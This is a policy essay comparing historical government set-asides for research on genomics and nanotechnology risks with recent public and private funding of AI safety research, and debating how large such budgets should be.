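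Higher pay can attract experienced people faster than training can produce them. Resolution pays much more than universities and non-profits usually do, but it cannot match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Hiring from a company's capability team adds a senior researcher to the field, but hiring from another safety non-profit does not.

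## Public money for studying the risks of genomics and nanotechnology

Since 1990 the US government has twice paid for research on a new technology's risks while also paying to develop the technology. The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA, reserved a fixed share of its budget for studying its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The National Nanotechnology Initiative supported research on whether very small particles harm people or the environment, but each agency chose how much to spend on it. The genome project's ELSI funding has lasted for more than thirty years and has supported a community of scholars, but they have had little say in the direction of genome research. Nanotechnology safety research has had closer ties to regulators but a smaller and less secure share of the money.

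### How the genome project came to reserve 5 per cent

James Watson, who had helped discover DNA's structure, became head of genome research at NIH in 1988. At a press conference that autumn, he told a reporter that the project would spend 3 to 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst, 1996) reports that this surprised the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH as much as it surprised researchers, although people often credit Congress with the idea. Juengst ran the NIH programme on these questions from 1990 to 1994. Two official planning studies had already discussed ethical problems, such as discrimination based on genetic tests, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for research on them.

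Watson may have wanted to protect the project from criticism. According to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, he later said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) repeats a harsher story from Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's advisory group. Andrews, who had by then left the group in protest, recalled Watson saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But a member of the group told Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, that Watson truly believed in the work. Watson had also insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist who was sceptical of the genome project, which suggests that silencing critics was not his only aim.

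The Department of Energy, the project's other sponsor, had no such plans until Senator Al Gore questioned one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. It then committed 3 per cent of its genome budget. NIH also started at 3 per cent and reached 5 per cent in 1991. In 1993 Congress legally required NIH to spend "not less than 5 percent". The law, which PolicyRisk reproduces, lets the director waive the minimum for ethics research in a year when too few proposals pass review, so a young field does not have to take more money than it can use well.

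The 5 per cent minimum has in practice also been close to a maximum. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that runs the programme, spent between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent of its budget for outside research on it each year from 2018 to 2021. Watson had suggested in 1991 that the share might reach 10 per cent by 1996. The programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). It grew mainly because the institute did. Other countries copied the idea. In 2001 the Dutch government reserved 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget, or about €7.6 million.

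### What the genome programme paid for

By the end of the 1999 financial year, NIH and the Department of Energy had spent more than $76 million on over 285 projects and conferences about the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genomics. NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000) counts about 625 articles, books, websites, broadcasts and other products that came from this work, or roughly one for every $120,000. By 2014, NHGRI alone had awarded nearly $317 million, according to *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014).

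Philosophers, historians and lawyers received some of the grants, but many others paid for studies of patients. Some early studies dealt with cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. After scientists found the gene responsible, laboratories could test healthy people for a faulty copy they might pass on to their children. The programme's advisers held a workshop on mass testing in September 1990. NIH called for proposals the next April and gave eight institutions a total of $1 million to begin studies in 1992. They studied how to explain the test to people and how the results affected them.

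By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, and Hanna thought the studies would come too late to contribute much to the policy debate. Hanna was right that the research was slow, but it was still needed in 1997, when NIH used the results at a conference where an independent panel made recommendations on testing. Professional bodies then began writing detailed guidelines, which they expected to finish in late 2000.

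The programme had qualified applicants from the start, because foundations had helped to build bioethics two decades earlier. According to Hanna, the first grants, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight men who had all published widely on their subjects. NHGRI lists Daniel Callahan, co-founder of the Hastings Center, among the people it has funded since. NIH suddenly became the world's largest public funder of bioethics research, as Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014) write in *Adapt or perish?*

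This money also drew scholars towards genetics and perhaps away from more urgent problems in medicine. At an early workshop, someone asked the geneticist Eric Lander whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology. He replied that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics".

NHGRI's review concluded in 2000 that the programme had created "a new and vital field of research". This was probably premature, because *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* (2016) describes the subject as only "starting to emerge as a field in its own right". By then the programme had begun to support the careers that a field needs. In 2020 it spent 18 per cent of its budget, about $4 million, on training, including three programmes for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

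### Whether the research changed policy

Hanna's main criticism was that the programme had "no authority to affect policy" and no clear way to get its findings to people who had it. She thought professors could be "dangerously naive" about policy, and they published in academic journals that few officials read. The advisory group had only seven members, and none came from the insurance industry or disability groups, although it advised on insurance and disability law. A House of Representatives committee made similar complaints in 1992 and recommended a separate advisory commission.

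Juengst replied that the programme could influence policy without a formal commission. Its grantees knew the subject well and could take their findings to whichever body had the power to act, whether a medical society, a federal agency or a state legislature. He called this arrangement an "un-commission".

The best evidence for his view comes from employment law. In April 1991 the advisory group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, to protect people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The commission adopted none of the group's recommendations in its regulations. Grantees, the programme's staff and officials elsewhere in government kept negotiating with the commission, and in March 1995 it agreed that disability law covers such people. Hanna wrote before this decision, so she could not take it into account.

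The programme's other successes are harder to establish. A grantee at Boston University drafted a genetic privacy bill, which Congress never passed but which encouraged legislation in several states. In 2008 Congress banned discrimination based on genetic information in health insurance and employment, and Benowitz writes that the programme's research helped bring this about. Dolan and colleagues add that the research informed an official report used as evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended the patenting of natural human genes.

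Benowitz worked for NHGRI, and Dolan works at a centre it funds. Insurers, patient groups and a congressional research office were also studying genetic discrimination, so the law might have passed without the programme. The employment ruling is stronger evidence of the programme's influence, because the commission refused a specific request and then reversed itself after years of pressure from people connected to the programme.

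### Whether it changed genome research

Some scientists resented the programme. After Watson described his plans to the heads of the NIH institutes in 1990, a senior official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Critics of the genome project worried instead that the grants would buy off people who might otherwise oppose it. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public-interest group, decided not to apply so that it could stay independent.

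The programme did not pay for research on whether the genome project was a good use of public money. Juengst accepted this limit, as did two early grantees, who thought the project was the wrong body to fund an assessment of its own importance. Juengst pointed out that peer review still gave grantees considerable freedom. The historian Lily Kay, for example, used her grant to criticise some of the ideas behind genome research. One geneticist said it was the only federal science programme he had seen that funded its own critics.

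The research changed how geneticists treat the people they study. It led to better consent forms, new rules for sharing genetic data and more careful use of stored tissue. Jean McEwen, who directed the programme, told Benowitz that it had its greatest effect on how scientists conduct genomics research. These changes matter to patients, but they did not slow or redirect the sequencing.

The advisory group was more ambitious about setting policy, and it did not last. Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, vetoed the group's plan for a book on genes and behaviour in early 1996. Andrews resigned as chair that February, complaining of interference. Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, called the 95 to 5 split between science and social research "absurd" and asked, "What about 50:50?" Collins denied stopping the group from expressing its opinions, but said its autonomy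 was limited because it was not a free-standing commission.

Collins and a Department of Energy official then appointed an outside committee to review the group. The Joint NIH/DOE Committee concluded in December 1996 that the group's task was too broad for one body and that policy work belonged in the office of the health secretary. It also conceded that perhaps no one inside the government could provide a fully independent critique of government research. The group's remaining members resigned, and it had ceased to exist by 1997. The law protected the 5 per cent that funded the grants, but not the advisory group, so the grants continued.

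### Safety research in the National Nanotechnology Initiative

A material that is harmless in large pieces may be dangerous as particles a few billionths of a metre across, for instance if workers inhale them. The 2003 law on nanotechnology required federal agencies to study such environmental, health and safety problems, but it did not reserve a share of the budget for this research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law set spending levels only until 2008. The House voted 407 to 6 to renew and amend the law, but the Senate did not act on the bill. The federal nanotechnology initiative continued because much of the law had no end date.

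The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* puts safety spending from 2005 to about 2012 at nearly $650 million. Total spending since 2001 was almost $18 billion, so safety research received about 3.6 per cent. The share is somewhat higher if we exclude 2001 to 2004, which the safety figure does not cover. In 2024 agencies spent 2.4 per cent on "responsible development", the closest category in recent budgets. The initiative has changed its categories, which may explain part of the fall. A 5 per cent minimum like the genome programme's would have required about $112 million in 2024, twice what the agencies spent.

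The table's figures are in millions of dollars, cover eight of the agencies, and come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

| Agency | All nanotechnology, 2024 | Responsible development, 2024 | Responsible development, 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 764.9 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
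| Department of Energy | 469.9 | 0 | 0 |
| National Science Foundation | 453.0 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| Defense Department (now Department of War) | 374.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 52.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 12.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
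| All agencies, including others | 2,248.3 | 53.9 | 15.5 |

The energy and defence departments spent $844 million on nanotechnology in 2024, including about $1 million on responsible development. For 2026, the president asked Congress to cut total nanotechnology funding by 32 per cent from its estimated 2025 level, and funding for responsible development by 68 per cent. Congress does not have to follow the request, but it shows how easily an administration can single out safety research for deeper cuts when no law sets a minimum.

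A working group coordinates safety research across the agencies. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI FY21 Budget Supplement* lists two chairs for the group, one from the occupational safety institute and one from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. These two agencies spent less than $11 million on nanotechnology in 2024, only $50,000 of it at the commission. The chairs could advise the large agencies, but their own agencies had little money to fund any missing research.

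Agencies also decided for themselves what to report as safety research, and outsiders disputed their figures. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 119 projects that agencies had classified as safety research in 2006. It found that 22 of them, which received about 18 per cent of the money, were not mainly about risks. Later that year a National Research Council committee concluded that the government's plan for safety research lacked essential parts of a research strategy. The six main recommendations of the latest outside review, by the National Academies in 2025, instead concern laboratories, equipment and access to them.

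### How the two programmes compare with AI

Some of nanotechnology's safety researchers worked for regulators, which gave them one advantage over the genome project's scholars. The Food and Drug Administration can use its own findings when it decides whether to approve a drug that contains nanoparticles, while a philosopher with a genome grant had to persuade somebody else to act. Neither group had much power over the agencies that funded the main research, but a regulator can restrict a dangerous product without those agencies' agreement.

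The genome project could draw on existing bioethicists, and the nanotechnology initiative could draw on toxicologists who already studied how dust and fibres damage the lungs. AI safety had few experts in 2015. It now has at least 1,100, many of them at institutes that private donors support, so it is closer to where bioethics was in 1990. They might still be too few for a very large programme. If a government reserved a third of its AI research budget for safety and ethics, as some researchers have proposed, it would probably need a waiver like the one in the genome law.

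A set-aside would apply to a much smaller share of AI research than it did of the genome project, which was mostly publicly funded. If a government spent $1 billion a year on making AI more capable and companies spent $19 billion, reserving 5 per cent of the public budget would provide $50 million, or 0.25 per cent of the total. The money also would not give the researchers it funded access to companies' unreleased models. To draw on companies' spending, a government would need another tool, such as a tax or a legal duty to pay for safety research.

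AI safety research is more technical than most of the genome programme, and closer to nanotechnology's safety research. A developer could use a better test for deception without waiting for a new law. But technical work is harder to classify. An auditor can easily tell a study of genetic privacy from DNA sequencing, while AI safety research often overlaps with capability research. Agencies could relabel their existing work even more easily than they could with nanotechnology, so a fixed percentage would mean little unless an outsider checked what they counted.

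The slow pace of such research is a further problem for AI safety. The cystic fibrosis studies took six years to go from a call for proposals to a national conference, and during that time the test improved but was still recognisably the same. An AI safety project on the same schedule could produce findings about models that developers had stopped using years earlier. Research on general methods would lose less of its value than a study of one model.

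## Government grants for AI safety research

Governments have begun to pay outside researchers for AI safety work, mostly through separate calls for proposals rather than a set-aside like the genome project's. Britain has set up several such programmes. The best documented, the Alignment Project, drew more than 800 applications in 2025, but its organisers no longer expect to hold the second round they had promised for 2026.

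| Programme | Launched | Amount | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | 2023 | $20 million, partly from donors | Second and last deadline passed in January 2024 |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | 2024 | £59 million | Running |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | 2024 | At most £4 million | Closed to applicants after 20 awards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute research programme | 2024 | C$27 million | Running, with 16 projects by February 2026 |
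| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | 2025 | Over £27 million, partly from companies and donors | Closed to applicants after about 60 awards |

### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the project on 30 July 2025. The project started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants usually ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. They pay for research on how to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to, and on how to build systems that won't try to do harm.

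*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, invited newcomers to the field as well as specialists to apply for grants. Applicants had six weeks to describe their idea in no more than 500 words, with a short timetable and budget. The institute's researchers judged these summaries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then worked with one of the researchers, called a research sponsor, to improve its plan.

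A sponsor could not sit on the panel that judged the final proposals. This guards against favouritism but still lets specialists do the initial screening, the stage at which Dario Amodei's support had saved several proposals in 2015.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that the 60 chosen projects came from eight countries. About one in 13 applications succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015.

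If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average award was about £450,000. At that average, funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that the institute rejected would have cost about £18 million more, though some of them may have been weak.

The round still suggests that the field can use much more money than it could ten years ago. In 2015, about $7 million over three years was enough to fund every proposal that reviewers considered among the strongest. The Alignment Project awarded about five times as much, mostly for shorter projects, although its reviewers may have applied different standards.

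### What the grants pay for

Several winners came from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study how rules and incentives affect behaviour. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and whether designers could influence its behaviour by making it forget some of what it has learned. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of system their training will produce.

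Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. In its design, one part of an AI system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio had signed the 2015 open letter and was already committed to the subject, so this grant probably did less to bring new people into the field. He also sits on the project's advisory board, and the institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

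Canada chose four of the projects, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes them. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to estimate how often a language model fails when failures are too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model fails once in ten million conversations, a test of one million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures. Jiang plans to use statistical methods designed for rare events.

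Yonatan Kahn, of the University of Toronto, will use simulated data from particle physics to study how AI systems learn and how their performance changes with size. Researchers know exactly what process generated the data, so they can check whether a model has learned it. The results could help make models more capable as well as safer, so it is hard to say how much of this grant counts as AI safety funding.

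### Terms that suit established researchers

The conditions make the grants better suited to funding research than to training researchers. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended 4 to 6 months for projects the institute funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The institute wanted work to start about two weeks after the parties signed an agreement.

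Applicants objected that they could not recruit anyone so quickly. The institute replied that applicants could include time for recruitment in their plans, and that it could accept a later start where necessary. But a researcher who leaves a job for a six-month post will soon have to look for work again.

The grants can pay the salaries of postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students while they work on a project. They do not cover a full four-year doctorate or separate training costs, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already. A doctoral student can lead a project only if the university employs them.

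The institute also usually pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their progress. A university can wait for the money, but a small non-profit may struggle to pay its staff in the meantime. These rules protect taxpayers if a project fails, but they make it harder for new organisations to take part.

The new awards are larger than those of 2015, but a short grant to an established professor may have only a temporary effect, as Myers found in a study of biomedical scientists.

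### How public and private funders share the cost

The project's first funders included British and Canadian public bodies, the AI company Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and several philanthropic organisations. In February 2026 the institute announced another £12 million and new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this.

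The funders share an application process, but they do not simply pool their money and choose projects together. Each may review and score proposals by its own criteria. Universities and non-profits receive grants, while companies may receive investment in exchange for shares. This lets a venture capital firm and a government department support the same programme under different rules.

The UK government's own share is uncertain because the institute's announcements do not say how much most partners gave. Subtracting OpenAI's money from the total gives the most that all the other funders could have contributed:

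£27 million − £5.6 million = £21.4 million

Public bodies therefore paid at most about 79 per cent. Amazon also promised up to £5 million of computing credits. If all of this counts towards the £27 million, public bodies paid at most £16.4 million, or about 61 per cent. Their true share is lower still, because Anthropic, Microsoft and the philanthropic funders also contributed. Some of the public money is not British, including C$1 million that the Government of Canada (2025) announced.

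OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its grant did not influence the selection process and let the project fund more proposals that experts had already reviewed. At the average award, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 more projects. Open Philanthropy's money played a similar role in 2015.

AI companies still have a conflict of interest when they pay for research on the risks of AI. Joining after the review limits a company's ability to steer the money, but if a programme needs company money for later rounds, its organisers have a reason to avoid research that would embarrass those companies.

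The total is also tiny by the companies' standards. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn calls £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development and asks how seriously the funders take the project. The comparison is a fair measure of priorities but a weaker measure of whether the researchers had enough money, since they were few and many of them work with mathematics or small experiments.

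### The missing second round

When the AI Security Institute named the grant winners in February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it still expects to offer other academic grants.

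The institute does not explain the change there, but money may be one reason. It says it awarded over £27 million in the first round, so a second round would need new contributions. Its own budget is also shrinking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave it £66 million for the 2025 financial year and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029–30. That is a 9 per cent cut, and inflation will further reduce the budget's value over those four years.

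The institute also lost Geoffrey Irving, who was its chief scientist when the Alignment Project began and now leads Resolution. His departure may have made a second round harder to run, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is up to $160 million, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

The delay matters most for applicants the institute encouraged but did not fund in the first round. It had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again. The 41 shortlisted teams had spent weeks improving theirs with expert help. Some will find private money, but others may return to their previous research.

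### Britain's other programmes

Britain's largest programme of this kind is Safeguarded AI, announced in 2024 with £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public agency that funds risky research. The programme's researchers want to use mathematical proofs to show that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. But a proof is only as reliable as the description of the world it is based on. Engineers might prove that an AI system will keep a power station at a safe temperature and still have an accident because their description didn't account for a faulty sensor.

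ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification and on how people would use verified systems, and marks the programme as still open for funding. An agency that commits £59 million to one approach gives researchers time to develop it, but takes a larger risk than if it spread the money among 60 ideas.

The AI Security Institute's first grant programme was much smaller. It announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 and later gave 20 teams up to £200,000 each. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those 82, and the institute chose the winners. The number of reviewers suggests that a government can find enough people to judge proposals if it defines the subject broadly.

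The grant programme defined AI safety very broadly. The winners included studies of AI in court decisions, wearable cameras and the training of union members. Such work may prevent real harm, but most of it has little to do with whether an advanced system might act against its developers' intentions. Counting all £4 million as alignment funding would greatly overstate the amount.

In March 2025 the institute opened another programme, the Challenge Fund, for research on misuse, cyber-attacks and ways of protecting AI systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its budget as £5 million, enough for 25 grants at the maximum of £200,000. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right test, but applicants have a strong incentive to say they meet it, and reviewers usually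 cannot check.

### Canada, the United States and other countries

Canada announced C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024. According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), C$27 million of it goes to a research programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research charity. The programme is meant to build a community of AI safety researchers across the country, so it is closer to deliberate field-building than most of the British grants. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs a separate programme on subjects the government chooses, such as cybersecurity.

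CIFAR had funded 16 projects by February 2026, including the four in the Alignment Project. Those four receive up to C$165,000 each for one year, or up to C$660,000 in total, and CIFAR may extend them for a second year. If the extensions must come from the C$1 million that Canada promised, what remains would cover only two. In March CIFAR announced more than C$1 million for research on social as well as technical problems, so its programme was still growing.

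In the United States, NSF started earlier, with a 2023 call for proposals named Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It offered $20 million over two rounds, part of it paid by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF sought systems that researchers could show with high confidence to be safe, including in situations the designers had not foreseen. It awarded $10.9 million that October and set the deadline for the second round in January 2024.

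The partnership gave the donors access to NSF's reviewers and to professors who might never apply to a small foundation. It also gave NSF a reason to fund a neglected subject without paying the full price. But it did not establish a permanent programme. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House called for more work of this kind in July 2025. NSF's general research budget was under pressure at the time.

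The European Union has mostly supported this research under the name "trustworthy AI", which includes privacy and fairness as well as safety. In 2020 it gave about €12 million to TAILOR, a network of universities and companies, in a grant that has since ended. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to provide technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Because the contracts were to help enforce a law, the Commission decided what the researchers would study.

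In Asia, Singapore committed S$50 million in 2022 to a centre for "digital trust" at Nanyang Technological University, and in 2024 it made the centre its AI safety institute. India approved a national AI programme in 2024 that included 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million) for "safe and trusted AI". Both amounts cover much more than alignment, so neither is a good measure of funding for alignment research.

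### Public spending on AI capability

No government publishes a budget for "capability research", so any comparison has to use broader categories. Britain's 2025 spending review provided £2 billion for the government's AI plan. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, £240 million of this, or 12 per cent, was for the AI Security Institute. The £2 billion also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, and money to expand public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold.

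The share that reaches safety researchers outside the institute is much lower than the 12 per cent, because the institute also has to pay for its own tests and more than 100 technical staff. Even if public bodies paid the highest possible share of the Alignment Project, their £21.4 million would equal only about 4 per cent of the Sovereign AI Unit's maximum budget.

DSIT plans to spend £150.3 million more on its digital economy work in 2026–27, mainly because of the extra computing capacity and the Sovereign AI Unit, while the institute's annual budget falls by £6 million. The increase is two and a half times the institute's budget.

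UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has also committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, this includes work the funder will carry out for DSIT, so adding it to the £2 billion could count some money twice. The £1.6 billion also cannot all count as capability research, because some will probably pay for medical uses of AI and some may pay for safety.

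Other countries show a similar gap:

| Government | Safety money | Wider AI spending | Safety as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million, announced in 2024 | C$2.4 billion package of which it was part, including C$2 billion for computing | 2 per cent |
| United States (NSF only) | $20 million over two rounds, partly from donors | Over $700 million a year on all AI research | About 1.4 per cent, at one round a year |
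| India | 204.6 million rupees | 103.7 billion rupees for the whole national programme | 0.2 per cent |

These shares are rough because they omit safety research that governments support through ordinary grants to computer scientists, and they count all computing as capability spending even though safety researchers use computers too. Correcting both errors would raise the shares, but only a very large correction would bring India's or NSF's figure near the 5 per cent that Congress reserved in the genome project.

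### Whether private donors came first

Private donors paid for the first formal round of AI safety grants eight years before NSF issued its call, which is close to the shortest delay among the older fields. The sequence is less clear for particular kinds of research. Transformer estimates that Open Philanthropy, its main funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. ARIA announced its £59 million programme the same year, but will spend it over several years.

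Private grants came before the public programmes but did not necessarily cause them. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made ministers much more interested in AI, and the British government had its own reasons for funding alignment research. When it launched the Alignment Project, it described trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and argued that alignment research would help remove that barrier. The US Navy funded oceanography for a similarly practical reason. In March 2026 the AI minister also cited the project when a member of Parliament asked how the government was preparing for a loss of control over AI (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

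Donors more plausibly helped by making experts available when governments wanted them. For example, the Alignment Project's advisory board includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee. NSF's call is clearer evidence of influence, because donors helped pay for it. The order of private and public funding was partly reversed in the Alignment Project, which OpenAI and several donors joined after the government had set it up and reviewed the applications.

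Public and private employers have also hired from each other. The AI Security Institute recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Irving later left it for a privately funded organisation. A government can therefore train or attract experts who later do donor-funded work, and researchers supported by donors can go on to advise a government.

So far, public money has added to private funding without replacing it. The 13 private funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million in 2025, roughly 16 times the value of the Alignment Project at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Unlike the foundations in the older fields, AI safety donors have increased their giving since the public programmes began.

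## Whether governments should fund AI safety research now, and how much

### The call for a third of AI research budgets

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known proposal for a safety budget. It calls for major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 24 authors are mostly computer scientists. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024, with one more author and the same recommended share.

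The paper describes this share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That is true only if capability research also gets about a third and the rest goes to other work, such as applications. If capability research gets all the rest, it gets twice as much as safety. According to The Logic, a Canadian news site, Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

The 2023 version argued that better AI would probably not solve some safety problems by itself. A more capable system can find more weaknesses in its tests and can produce false answers that look convincing. The *Science* version added that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. It also suggested alternatives to grants, such as prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises, before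 a product exists, to buy one that meets its standard.

Neither version explains why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half, so the figure is best understood as a statement of priorities. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, one of the authors, said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* that a third "should be the minimum". TIME reported in 2023 that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May.

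Chinese and Western scientists in the IDAIS (2023) series of meetings used the same fraction, asking leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They asked governments to fund university and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The Chinese text, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, describes AI safety as a common global interest that deserves public and private investment.

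The public AI budgets of Britain, Canada, India and NSF all fall far short of a third. OpenAI had made a promise before either group did. Gan notes that in 2023 it pledged to spend, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that lobbies on AI policy, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and both of the team's leaders resigned.

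A third of a public funder's AI research budget would be a large but imaginable sum to spend on safety. NSF spends more than $700 million a year on AI research, and a third of that is about $233 million. At $250,000 per researcher, that would pay for about 930 people, nearly as many as the whole field had in the 2025 headcount.

A third of the whole industry's spending would be a very different amount. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that donors give about $1 to AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in AI capabilities. To reach a third of the combined total, safety would need $200 for every $400, or 200 times what donors give. If donors gave $566 million in 2025, that would be about $113 billion a year, some of which companies and governments already spend. This would pay for more than 450,000 researchers at $250,000 each, so nearly all the money would have to buy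 computing power.

### Funding safety in proportion to capability

The idea that public money should follow charitable money predates the first AI safety grants. Bill Hibbard, who was supporting his own research with his pension, wrote in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the main organisation studying AI safety relied mostly on donations and that public funding was the "obvious next step".

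Bengio and colleagues want safety funding to grow with spending on capabilities. If a government doubles its AI research budget from $700 million to $1.4 billion, a safety programme fixed at $20 million falls from 2.9 to 1.4 per cent of the total. A programme set at a third of the budget would grow from $233 million to $467 million. A government that funds both safety and capabilities research can also improve the balance without finding new money, by giving safety more of the next increase.

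The economic case for spending heavily does not depend on concern for distant generations. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the sums Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Those sums imply that avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger lies in the next 20 years, this could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1 per cent was worthwhile.

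That would be roughly $300 billion a year in the United States, but it is not a research budget. Jones's answer depends on how much danger each dollar removes, and the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of the runs of his main simulation. His model supports a large effort if the research works, but a government can't use it to predict whether the research will work.

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe may still want safety research for commercial reasons. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argues that companies and government agencies will not get the full benefit of AI until they can trust it. The British government used a similar argument for the Alignment Project. This argument makes public funding easier to defend, but it could also steer the money towards ordinary product reliability, which companies already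 have good reasons to pay for.

The main practical objection is that the field could not absorb a sudden jump to a third, and agencies would be tempted to relabel other research to meet the target. The proposal makes relabelling easier because it covers "ethical use" as well as safety. An agency could meet the target by counting studies of AI in courtrooms and hospitals, without funding any research on systems that resist human control. Agencies overcounted nanotechnology safety research when only a few per cent of the budget was at stake, and a target of a third would give them a much stronger incentive to overcount.

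A government could reduce this problem by moving towards the target in steps, starting at 5 per cent, with a waiver like the genome programme's and an outside check on what the agency counts as safety research. This keeps the principle that safety should grow with capability, but drops the claim that a third is the right share today.

Politicians may also interfere with what researchers study. Members of Congress have already attacked some AI safety grants, and the genome programme's set-aside did not save its outspoken advisory group. A fixed share would protect the size of a safety budget better than its independence. A minister could keep spending a third and still decide that research on bias, or on the loss of human control, no longer counted as safety research.

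### Waiting for tested methods and competent reviewers

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, thinks donors should pay for long experiments in solving social problems, collect evidence about the results, and then ask a legislature to expand what worked. He described this approach in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate with Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving. Reich was discussing philanthropy in general and did not say that governments should hold back on AI safety, but his view provides the clearest argument for holding back.

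On this view, donors bear the cost of early failures, and voters can look at the evidence before they pay. The history of AI safety offers some support for this. Few of the 2015 grants dealt with deep learning, and a government that had spent $700 million on the same mix of projects would have repeated that mistake on a hundred times the scale. It would also have created laboratories and professorships that depended on its chosen subjects staying in fashion.

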